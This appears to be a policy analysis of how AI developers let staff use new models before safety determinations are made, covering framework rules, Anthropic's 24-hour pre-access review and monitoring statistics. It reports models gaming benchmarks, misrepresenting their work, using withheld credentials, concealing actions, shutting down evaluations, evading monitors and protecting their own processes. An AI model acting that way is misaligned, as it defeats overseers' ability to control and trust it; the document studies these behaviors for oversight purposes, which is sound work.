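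Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require internal use to wait for the assessment result, so nobody needs an exception to start it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures in place of the required safeguards. They also make the main decisions under version 3.4. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

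The power to decide whether a rule applies may matter more than formal exceptions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether an internal system is covered, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and someone at Google decides whether a use is high-risk. Deciding that a rule does not apply has the same practical effect as granting an exception, but nobody has to justify an exception.

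### When nobody knows whether the threshold is crossed

A rule of the form "if the model crosses the threshold, apply the safeguards" gives engineers no usable guidance when a model first becomes available, because the developer does not know whether the model crosses the threshold until the assessment is finished. If the rule depends on what the model can actually do, the developer may already be breaking it without knowing. If it depends on what the developer has found, the developer has no duty to apply the safeguards yet.

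Most duties in the frameworks apply only once the developer has made a finding. Anthropic's reporting duty depends on what "we have determined", and Google's conditions depend on what its assessment "indicates". OpenAI uses the word "reach", which could refer to the model's real ability, but the Safety Advisory Group normally determines whether a model has reached that point. Tying duties to findings lets the developer know whether it is complying, but it also means that a slow assessment postpones the duty, even when the delay is unintentional, such as one caused by a shortage of evaluators.

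A framework can set a default for the period before the assessment result arrives. Under a permissive default, the developer treats a new model as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise, while under a cautious default, it treats the model as above the threshold until someone rules that out. The developer can revise either assumption when the result arrives, so the defaults differ only in who bears the risk of error until then.

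Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent during the pending period if it is, and C the burden of applying them for that period. The safeguards are worth applying if p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C/H. If H is 50 times C, for example, the developer should apply them once p exceeds 2 percent. The permissive default amounts to assuming that p is below C/H before the assessment is finished, and the cautious default to assuming that it is above.

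When the possible harm is severe and the safeguard is easy to apply, this favors caution even if the model is probably harmless. Logging every action of an internal agent is a burden, but a much smaller one than a successful attack by the agent on the company's own systems. The case for caution is weaker when the safeguard is to stop work. Under OpenAI's framework, treating every untested model as Critical would mean halting its development until tests had cleared it. OpenAI's forecast clause avoids this very disruptive default by covering only models that seem to be heading for Critical.

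Another weakness of a strict cautious default is that tests may never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic was already finding this harder to rule out for automated research in February 2026. A developer that could not rule it out would have to keep the safeguards indefinitely, even if its model was below the threshold. That may be acceptable for monitoring, but a ban on use would be hard to sustain.

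A developer could instead apply the cautious default only to safeguards it already has. If the previous model needed monitoring and restricted access, the next one would start with the same protections and keep them until tests showed it did not need them. This would take little extra work because the systems already exist. It would prevent a more capable model from starting with weaker controls than its predecessor, though it would not protect against a wholly new danger.

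Under its framework, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model it has fine-tuned or distilled from one found to be below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. (Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.) This rule is sensible for a compressed copy but riskier after heavy reinforcement learning, and it depends on someone noticing when the new training may have made the model significantly more capable.

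At the High level, OpenAI's framework mostly implies that staff may use a model while the result is pending. If a system appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will "start to work on safeguards" before the formal determination, but this does not commit it to restricting use until they are ready. At the Critical level, the forecast clause moves OpenAI toward restricting use while the result is pending, as its handling of Astra showed.

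Google's framework implies that staff may use a model while the result is pending. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness is a partial exception. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that, without additional mitigations, the model would significantly undermine human control, so doubt is enough to trigger the stricter rules. But Google has to assess the model to establish that doubt, and the framework does not require an assessment before the first internal use.

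Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a fuller cautious default, under which the company would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if a completed comprehensive assessment could not show that it was far enough below. Anthropic used this reasoning when it provisionally applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The default applied only after an assessment had ended inconclusively, so it did not require staff to treat a model as dangerous while the result was pending.

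Version 3.4 comes close to permitting staff use by default, because its special duties for internal models begin only once a determination is made. Its threshold for misaligned systems is worded more cautiously. If it is "plausible" that models with extensive access could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, the developer should make a strong argument that they will not. However, this is an industry-wide recommendation, and in its own plan Anthropic commits only to describing the risk in its reports.

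Some thresholds depend on evidence that only internal use can supply. One of Google's research thresholds requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with substantially faster progress as a result. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time one took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic would count an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress. A rule that barred all internal use until evaluators had settled these questions would be circular, because the evaluators would need results from that use.

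That is a good argument against an absolute ban, but it does not justify opening a model to everyone. All three developers also have research thresholds based on what a model can do, such as replacing a team of researchers, and evaluators can test for those abilities in a closed environment. If they still need evidence from real work, the developer can start to gather it by running a small monitored pilot and comparing the pilot group's progress with that of colleagues who use the older model.

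### Why developers leave internal use flexible

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

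This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it is much weaker against a short wait before staff use, because a developer that tests a model for several days before opening it to the company can still compete. Internal models change quickly, and the delays would add up if new versions arrived every week. But a developer could reserve the full wait for models that differ substantially from the last one it assessed. Google already uses this approach to decide which new versions need a full assessment before release.

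Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A policy that fixed the tests in advance might soon require the wrong ones. This is a good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but Anthropic could still commit to finishing whatever assessment it considered suitable before a certain kind of use began. The quality of that assessment would depend on the company's judgment, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good one. It expects that the best solution is for outside parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

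Google largely leaves internal misuse out of its deployment rules because it considers background checks, access restrictions and other baseline controls effective against insider risk at its current misuse thresholds. An employee is easier to identify than an anonymous member of the public, and the company can revoke access quickly. Yet the same version of the framework recommends extra security against insiders who might steal or alter the weights. Google could reasonably answer that a thief can remove a model's safeguards and pass it on, while the company can still identify an employee who misuses it at work and revoke their access. But the ability to revoke access gives less protection if an attack takes only an hour.

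Background checks on staff also don't make an agent trustworthy. A loyal employee can start an agent that takes a destructive shortcut, and Google's main rule for that danger applies only after a model has reached a research or misalignment threshold. Google justifies its flexibility more generally by proportionality, which it describes as balancing safety with innovation. On that principle, staff should not have to wait as long to use a chat assistant without access to sensitive systems as to use an agent that edits security software. But proportionality could equally support a short assessment before staff use such an agent, including when Google does not yet know whether the model has reached a threshold.

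Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI also wrote in the framework that stronger controls had not been necessary by April 2025 because its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. While that was true, using a model a few weeks before its assessment ended was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This reason for flexibility no longer applied once OpenAI was developing Astra.

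## How long the determination takes and what it rests on

The frameworks mostly let staff use a new model while its assessment is pending, so the length of the assessment matters. In the best-documented case, Claude Mythos Preview, staff had the model for up to 42 days before Anthropic made its capability determination. Part of that time went into slow tests and checking their results. But Anthropic also relied on how the model performed in its employees' daily work, and it could not have gathered that evidence if they had waited for the determination before using the model.

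### From test results to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains how the company turns test results into a finding. Evaluators test several snapshots of the model while training continues. They judge the model on its release candidates and on the trend across snapshots, which can show that a dangerous ability is growing quickly even while the latest score looks acceptable. They draw on automated tests, trials with human participants, outside assessments, and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

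The slow tests may use a different version of the model from the quick ones. Anthropic ran its automated tests for biological and chemical risks on several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score among them. Red teaming and human trials take longer, so the company ran those on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It then compared automated scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot's dangerous abilities were similar to those of the released model. This approach lets the slow tests start sooner, but it relies on the automated tests, which can miss a difference in ability between two snapshots that both score near the top.

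Elicitation also takes time. Evaluators study the model's failures and rewrite their prompts in response, with no obvious point at which to stop. They also have to check that the scores are genuine. In one test of research skills, Mythos Preview made a program look faster by moving the work outside the part that the test timed. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts and had people review the best-scoring ones. It also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and it repeated its tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether the scores changed. The company admits that it found some oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate its models. A faster assessment might have missed these oversights.

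Experts in each area then write up the findings, and other staff comment on them. Anthropic gave the full text of a separate assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. It asked reviewers whether the cuts in the public version were appropriate.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives this material and decides how the new model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive or a designee decides. At Google DeepMind, an unnamed "governance function" decides.

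Whoever makes the determination may also have to decide what a threshold means. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" certain groups make them. Anthropic accepted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they made people more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and found that Mythos Preview fell short of that. It expected to revise the wording, and had done so by August.

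In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should honor a threshold even when they think crossing it "should not count", because a company rushing towards a release will find reasons to make an exception. Anthropic's reading was sensible here, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses does not help identify the dangerous ones. But the company chose that reading while deciding whether a particular model had crossed the threshold, which is when thezvi expects companies to rationalize.

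A determination takes less work if the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview crossed its lower weapons threshold, which covers known weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway. In such cases the company may analyze the threshold in less detail, because the answer would not change the protections. The pending period could therefore be shorter for a developer that starts with strict protections than for one that hopes to show they are unnecessary.

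### The timeline for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview for widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review. It published the system card on 7 April, 42 days later. On the same day, it announced that a limited number of partner organizations would get the model for defensive security work.

The Responsible Scaling Officer must have made the determination before the card came out, but Anthropic's account of the decision process does not give the date. The company applied the thresholds as worded in version 3.1 of its policy, which it adopted in April, so the officer probably approved the determination's final text in the last week of the 42 days. The main conclusions could have been clear earlier. The pending period was at most 42 days and, if the approval came in that last week, at least 36.

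The model changed while employees were using it. They received an early version in February, but most of the published results come from the final snapshot. The determination therefore applies most directly to that snapshot and less directly to the versions staff used for most of the period. Some of the worst behavior in the system card came from early internal versions.

Waiting for an outside review would have taken much longer. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR began the review on 6 March, ten days after Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview. It sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published the final review on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then staff had been using Mythos Preview for 73 days. The review was useful for judging Anthropic's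 methods, but it could not have informed the decision to give staff the model.

Only partial timelines are available for other models. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models, so early staff use is routine there. But this does not show how long staff had the model before the determination. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical 25 days after its public warning in August 2026, but much of its work with the model was on hold during that time. The interval shows how quickly a developer can settle an urgent question, but not how long OpenAI's employees normally use a model before a determination.

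### What staff use adds to the evidence

For dangers such as biological weapons, evaluators can gather most of their evidence in closed trials. Automated research is harder to assess this way because Anthropic's early-warning tests have become too easy. In one task, speeding up a piece of code, Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. The model exceeded the top human performance thresholds on every task in the suite, as had the models just before it. Anthropic still publishes some of these scores for comparison but no longer bases its determination on them.

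Another source of evidence is the pace of progress. To measure it, Anthropic adapted the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in many school exams. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability A solves a problem of difficulty D is 1/(1 + e^−(A−D)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this curve to results from about 300 models puts them all on one scale, even though none has results on every benchmark. Anthropic then divides the recent rate of improvement by an earlier rate. If models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 15, the ratio is 1.5.

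If the ratio shows no acceleration, Anthropic can be fairly sure that AI is not speeding up its progress, but if it does show one, Anthropic has to find out why. Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing research, though it was less confident in its overall conclusion on automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The measure also lags. The jump to Mythos Preview could reflect help from the models Anthropic used while building it, but any help from Mythos Preview itself will show up only in later models. A developer therefore can't use this trend to learn how much a new model speeds up research before its researchers have started using it.

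METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview in a similar survey.

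| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Answers suggesting that the model might replace an entry-level researcher | 5 at first | 1 thought it already could; 4 gave it a 50 percent chance with three months of work on the surrounding software |
| Follow-up with those staff | Yes: 4 moved to a chance below 50 percent, and 1 never answered the question directly | No |

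METR considered the small sample a minor weakness and the answer options a more serious one. The most reassuring option was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Even a unanimous result therefore could not have shown that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording and the follow-up may also have made the model look weaker than it was. The survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. From its experience with randomized trials of programmers, METR also doubted that employees can judge well how much AI affects their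 work. It was especially doubtful that employees who had not used a model much could estimate what the model could do at its best.

About three in ten employees initially gave a worrying answer for each of the two models, although Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. With so few people surveyed, the similarity could be chance. It could also mean that employees expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve. In either case, the survey is a poor way to detect that a model is approaching a threshold.

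METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic's published evidence alone would not have been enough. Anthropic had no record of public use when it made its determination, and no developer has one for a model that staff are using before release.

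For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the survey less weight. Anthropic found the model below the threshold mainly because employees had used it extensively in their daily work and the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked with employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic conceded that the basis for such a judgment is hard to explain to outsiders when the model does so well on formal tests.

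Anthropic published several examples of failures to illustrate the point. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial that still had factual errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments on a piece of code, most of which retested the same version to get a lucky measurement. Few researchers would work like this, and a test with a clear right answer might not expose such failures. But Anthropic chose the examples to support a conclusion it had already reached, and they do not show how often such failures occur.

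They also matter less if a model can speed up research without replacing researchers. METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, even with humans still setting the direction. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called dramatic acceleration through narrower abilities unlikely by default. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that dramatic acceleration would take either abilities broad enough to replace many senior researchers and engineers, or extreme specialized abilities in core areas of AI research. It expected people to readily notice such specialized abilities without a formal measurement. That may well be true, but it makes the determination depend even more on people who are already using the model.

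Anthropic also used such evidence to assess alignment. The main behavioral evidence in the system card includes reports from pilot use and results from automated monitoring.

### Testing a model through the work it is waiting to do

A rule that forbade all staff use before the determination would be circular for automated research, because the developer needs evidence from that use to make the determination. The developer would have to break the rule, leave the model unused or decide on weaker evidence. For Mythos Preview, the weaker evidence would have been tests the model had already mastered, a noisy trend and outside testers' results.

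This circularity affects only some thresholds. Anthropic's finding on novel weapons came from experts, human trials and automated tests, none of which required employees to use the model for ordinary work. A developer could finish these assessments before giving staff access to a model, which would delay staff use but lose very little evidence.

For automated research, a small, supervised pilot group could supply the evidence before the developer opens the model to the rest of its staff. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview for widespread use on the first day, but surveyed only 18 people. A few dozen researchers could have answered the same questions and provided the same sort of examples of failures. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have had fewer people to observe but could have observed them more closely.

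To get better evidence from such a group, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, an option for chances below 1 percent, and a clear account of what access each person had and for how long. A developer could go further and assign comparable tasks at random to the new model or the old one, then compare the results. This would measure the difference directly rather than relying on employees' impressions of their own speed.

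A small group takes longer to find rare faults. Suppose a model does something destructive once in every 10,000 sessions. The developer needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Fifty people who each run 20 sessions a day would take 30 days to reach that number, while 2,000 people would take less than a day. But the model is no safer per session with the larger group, and supervisors can check 1,000 sessions a day far more carefully than 40,000.

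A pilot also cannot show directly whether a model has doubled the pace of a whole company's research. If 50 out of 1,000 researchers each produced twice as much, total output would rise by only 5 percent, which the developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The developer would have to estimate the company-wide effect from the pilot group's results, so a provisional determination makes sense. It could use the pilot to decide whether to give more people access to the model, then revise the determination as evidence from wider use came in.

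Developers can also reduce their dependence on staff by turning past staff work into a test. Anthropic's internal evaluation, CoBench, consists of 449 real problems from its own research and development. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects a system that could fully replace its technical staff to score at least 85 percent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, so the test can still measure improvement, and evaluators could run it in a closed environment before any employee had access. However, Mythos 5, a later model, scored only 50.3 percent, although it was ahead of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A developer that relied on only one of these measures could rank its own models incorrectly.

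### When no release is planned

A planned release gives evaluators a deadline. Anthropic had no such deadline for Model 2, its most capable model in July 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Although Anthropic called the model exploratory, staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that its output included training data for AI models.

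Without a release there was no launch to prompt a system card, and Anthropic assessed Model 2 in its August Risk Report. The report came out on 14 August and, as thezvi notes, covered events up to 15 July. If staff were already using Model 2 heavily by that date, at least 30 days of heavy use passed before the assessment appeared in public, and the pending period may have begun well before that. (Anthropic's duty to report such a model runs on a separate timetable.)

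The evidence on how far Model 2 had advanced was mixed. It scored 62.8 percent on CoBench, 12.5 points above Mythos 5. On the general index it led by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. thezvi equates that lead to roughly a month of progress, but guesses that the index understates the model because Anthropic did not train it in a broad range of skills. CoBench is probably the better guide to the risks of internal use, since its problems come from the work the model does inside the company. By either measure, Model 2 could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company described the advance as smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

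Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. It was less confident of this than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. It also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", a change Axios attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

If evaluators discover a serious danger in a release candidate, the company can delay the launch. If they discover it in a model like Model 2, which engineers already depend on, the company has to withdraw the model and may have to examine the code and training data it has produced. This disruption grows with every week of use, so the later the company decides, the more reason it has to reach a reassuring conclusion. This is a strong argument for making at least a provisional determination while only a pilot group has the model, whether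 or not the company intends to release it.

Outsiders also have less evidence. METR had compared Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 with its own tests and with months of public use, but the public has never used Model 2. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi points out that it had not done so for the August report. METR did review the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the last events the report covered.

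## Short safety reviews before staff get access

A capability determination takes weeks, so a safety check before any staff use has to be much shorter. Until Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no separate check of this kind. It used capability and safety evaluations run during training to judge when a snapshot was ready, then immediately gave staff access. Those snapshots could work as agents in the company's coding tools, including a mode that lets an agent run many commands without user approval.

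This practice was easier to defend when each new model closely resembled the last. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview system card, argues that staff and customers had used the company's earlier models heavily without seeing signs that any of them pursued dangerous goals, so a similar model from a similar training process probably would not either. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier jumps.

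### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Early training results suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal infrastructure or act against the company from inside its systems, so it held back the first usable version for 24 hours before giving staff access in February 2026. During that time, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

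Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated auditor probed the model's behavior. The team repeated this audit after suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

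Other assessments measured abilities that would make misconduct harder to notice, such as evading safeguards or reasoning without writing anything down. The team also checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The team then reviewed the model's recent behavior in reinforcement learning and ran it on a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents.

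The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before Anthropic lifted the block on agentic use. In its account, Anthropic doesn't specify what result would have kept the block in place. The safety review focused mainly on alignment, not capability thresholds.

### What the review found and what it missed

The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (harmful aims that a model pursues consistently), and the team recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one case it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

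Some findings were less reassuring. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also reason more without writing it down, so reviewers who read its written reasoning might miss harmful planning. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. Anthropic considered such behavior harder to spot than before but still detectable. That judgment mattered because monitoring was about to become the main way to find whatever the review had missed.

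The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Early versions of the model got around restrictions to finish their tasks, sometimes by using credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. When asked to stop a single evaluation, one version shut down all similar evaluations running across the company.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It adjusted the model's training in response and found the final version much improved. But it acknowledged that when it first deployed the early versions, it had not known how much risk they posed, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

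In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agent sessions, its greatest concern. The automated auditor had difficulty faking long sessions convincingly. Limiting access to a few people protected the company but also reduced the variety of situations the model encountered. The deadline encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have tried the tests on an earlier snapshot, so it could fix any problems with them before the 24 hours began.

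All the versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated what the model was inclined to do. The added risk came from what the model was able to do and from the new uses staff found for it. Because it was reliable, staff often gave it more access and checked on it less frequently than they had with earlier models. Even with more time, a week of recorded prompts could not have reproduced these changes in use, because staff had written those prompts for older models.

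### Sampling rare behavior

A short review also tends to miss rare behavior because, like a small pilot group, it yields few samples. If a behavior occurs with probability p in each independent sample, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). ln(0.05) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p.

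Anthropic published upper bounds on how often several behaviors occurred. For each bound, the table shows how many samples a review would need and the chance that 2,900 samples would include at least one case. Anthropic ran roughly that many sessions on each model in the automated audit for its June 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That audit was part of a full assessment, so 2,900 is a generous figure for a one-day review.

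| Behavior in early versions of Mythos Preview | Upper bound on rate | Samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 2,900 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | 0.01 percent of completions | 30,000 | 25 percent |
| Breaking a rule and trying to conceal it | 0.001 percent of interactions | 300,000 | 2.9 percent |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | 0.0002 percent of completions | 1.5 million | 0.6 percent |
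| Clear cover-ups in Claude Code | 1 in a million transcripts | 3 million | 0.3 percent |

The true rates were below these bounds, so a review would have needed more samples than the table shows. The units also differ, because a completion is a single model response, while a transcript records a whole session and may contain hundreds of completions. If each of the 2,900 audit sessions contained 100 completions, the audit would cover 290,000 completions and might include up to 29 attempts to get around restrictions.

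That makes the first row look much easier, but completions from the same session are not independent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview mostly tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or bug blocked its work. Suppose this happens in one session in 1,000, each session has 100 completions, and the model makes ten attempts in an affected session. The overall rate is still 0.01 percent of completions. But a reviewer who collects 30,000 completions has only 300 sessions, and the chance that any of them contains the problem is 26 percent, instead of the 95 percent expected if completions were independent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 sessions, or 300,000 completions.

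Long sessions are much harder to sample than single answers. A developer with enough computers can generate 30,000 short answers in parallel in a few minutes. It can also run thousands of agent sessions at once, but each needs a realistic set of files, tools and obstacles, and a session that lasts more than a day can't finish within a 24-hour window. Reviewers then have to find the real cases among the false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 1.5 million completions, they get 1,500 false alarms along with about three real cases.

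A serious incident might not have occurred in a single day even across all of the company's own work. A few dozen incidents, spread evenly over the six weeks between the first staff access and the system card, come to somewhat less than one a day. Even at an average of one a day, 37 percent of days would have none. The testing group did only a small fraction of the company's work, so it would probably have seen no serious incidents in a day.

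Searching training records takes less work, because they exist before any employee has access. In an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes. At that rate, a sample of about 6,000 independent episodes would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behavior during training before it opened the model to staff, which raised some concern, but it could not tell how the behavior would carry over to real work. A larger sample would not have helped much, because the difficulty was in interpreting the evidence.

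The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic later found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral test suite. If those transcripts were worthless, a reviewer could compensate by collecting about 40 percent more transcripts, but no number would be enough if the model's suspicion is strongest in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave. The suppressed-awareness audit addressed this danger directly, though only for situations the auditor could simulate.

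### How the review changed for later models

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the review had been worthwhile and that it would do the same for future models, with practice runs and more evaluations inside the tools agents use in practice. The August Risk Report describes a later review process before internal deployment, which according to thezvi had a "much shorter duration" for practical reasons and mostly involved discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence came from older snapshots. Anthropic also began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls.

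On this account, the later review relied less on a quick round of new tests and more on existing evidence and a cautious start. Evaluators can test an older snapshot for weeks, so they can run the long agent sessions that the 24-hour review lacked. But the model may have changed since that snapshot, and a discussion among stakeholders adds no evidence about the new one.

The limited deployment does add such evidence. It also eases the conflict Anthropic had identified between protecting the company and testing the model in varied situations, because the model does real work where mistakes can do less damage. These settings may still differ from the rest of the company. If better controls also limit the model's access, it will have fewer of the opportunities that led to trouble with Mythos Preview.

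thezvi was very happy to see a formal review but doubted that a short one should come first. If internal deployment is the biggest danger, then the main review should come before widespread internal use. thezvi also disliked the reliance on older snapshots, while conceding that it was unclear how to avoid it without great expense, and expected that developers would increasingly have to accept such expense. Anthropic was not in a position where time was free. Axios reported in August that it was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk.

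System cards for later models show that rare misbehavior continued to appear during internal use. Staff used Mythos 5 snapshots extensively before the June release, and Anthropic found that the model got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In one case, several agents accidentally sharing a workspace shut down one another's programs and tried to protect their own. By then, Anthropic had made its audits more realistic by using its own code and real isolated computers, and the model seemed to have trouble telling the audits from ordinary use.

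In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. The review in February had found a similar ability in Mythos Preview.

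Readers can't easily judge a pre-access review from these cards, which mostly report on final snapshots. The issues that matter most for early staff access are the ones that come up during development. For the June card, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it to check a draft of the alignment section. Its review described the section as fair, but noted that it did not cover every issue the company had found and dealt with during development.

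### Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its safety review between isolated research and internal deployment, also tests how easily the company can monitor the model. A short review is much better suited to testing a monitor than to searching for rare misbehavior, because the developer can stage violations and count how many the monitor catches instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. By the same arithmetic as before, if the monitor catches all of 60 independent staged violations, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of violations like them. A team could run this test in a day. However, real violations may not resemble the staged ones, especially if the model is good at hiding side tasks.

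Google DeepMind's approval step for high-risk internal deployments applies only after a model is found to have reached a threshold. Anthropic introduced its review because of early signs during training, before it had any such finding. Google DeepMind's trigger is more clearly defined, but an early sign is more useful for a model that nobody has fully assessed.

Developers' practices already varied. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked five developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Their answers included "before", "after" and a partial version, in which only outside tests for certain dangers, such as scheming and cyberattacks, came first. Outside tests differ from a company's own review, but the answers show that at least one developer had finished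 them before giving staff broad access to a model.

### Whether a coarse check is worth having

A 24-hour review would probably have caught a model that readily agreed to steal its own weights. Under the earlier practice, such a model might already have been running as an agent in Anthropic's systems. Ruling that out is worth a day's delay. The review also produced useful warnings about concealment and fabricated work, even though Anthropic went ahead.

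Passing a review should reduce concern about some dangers much more than others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a new snapshot has a blatant problem and a 50 percent chance that it has a rare but serious one. If the review catches nine in ten blatant problems, a pass lowers the first chance to about 0.2 percent. If it catches one in twenty rare problems, a pass lowers the second chance only to about 49 percent. Someone who hears that the model "passed its safety review" may assume that both chances fell as sharply as the first.

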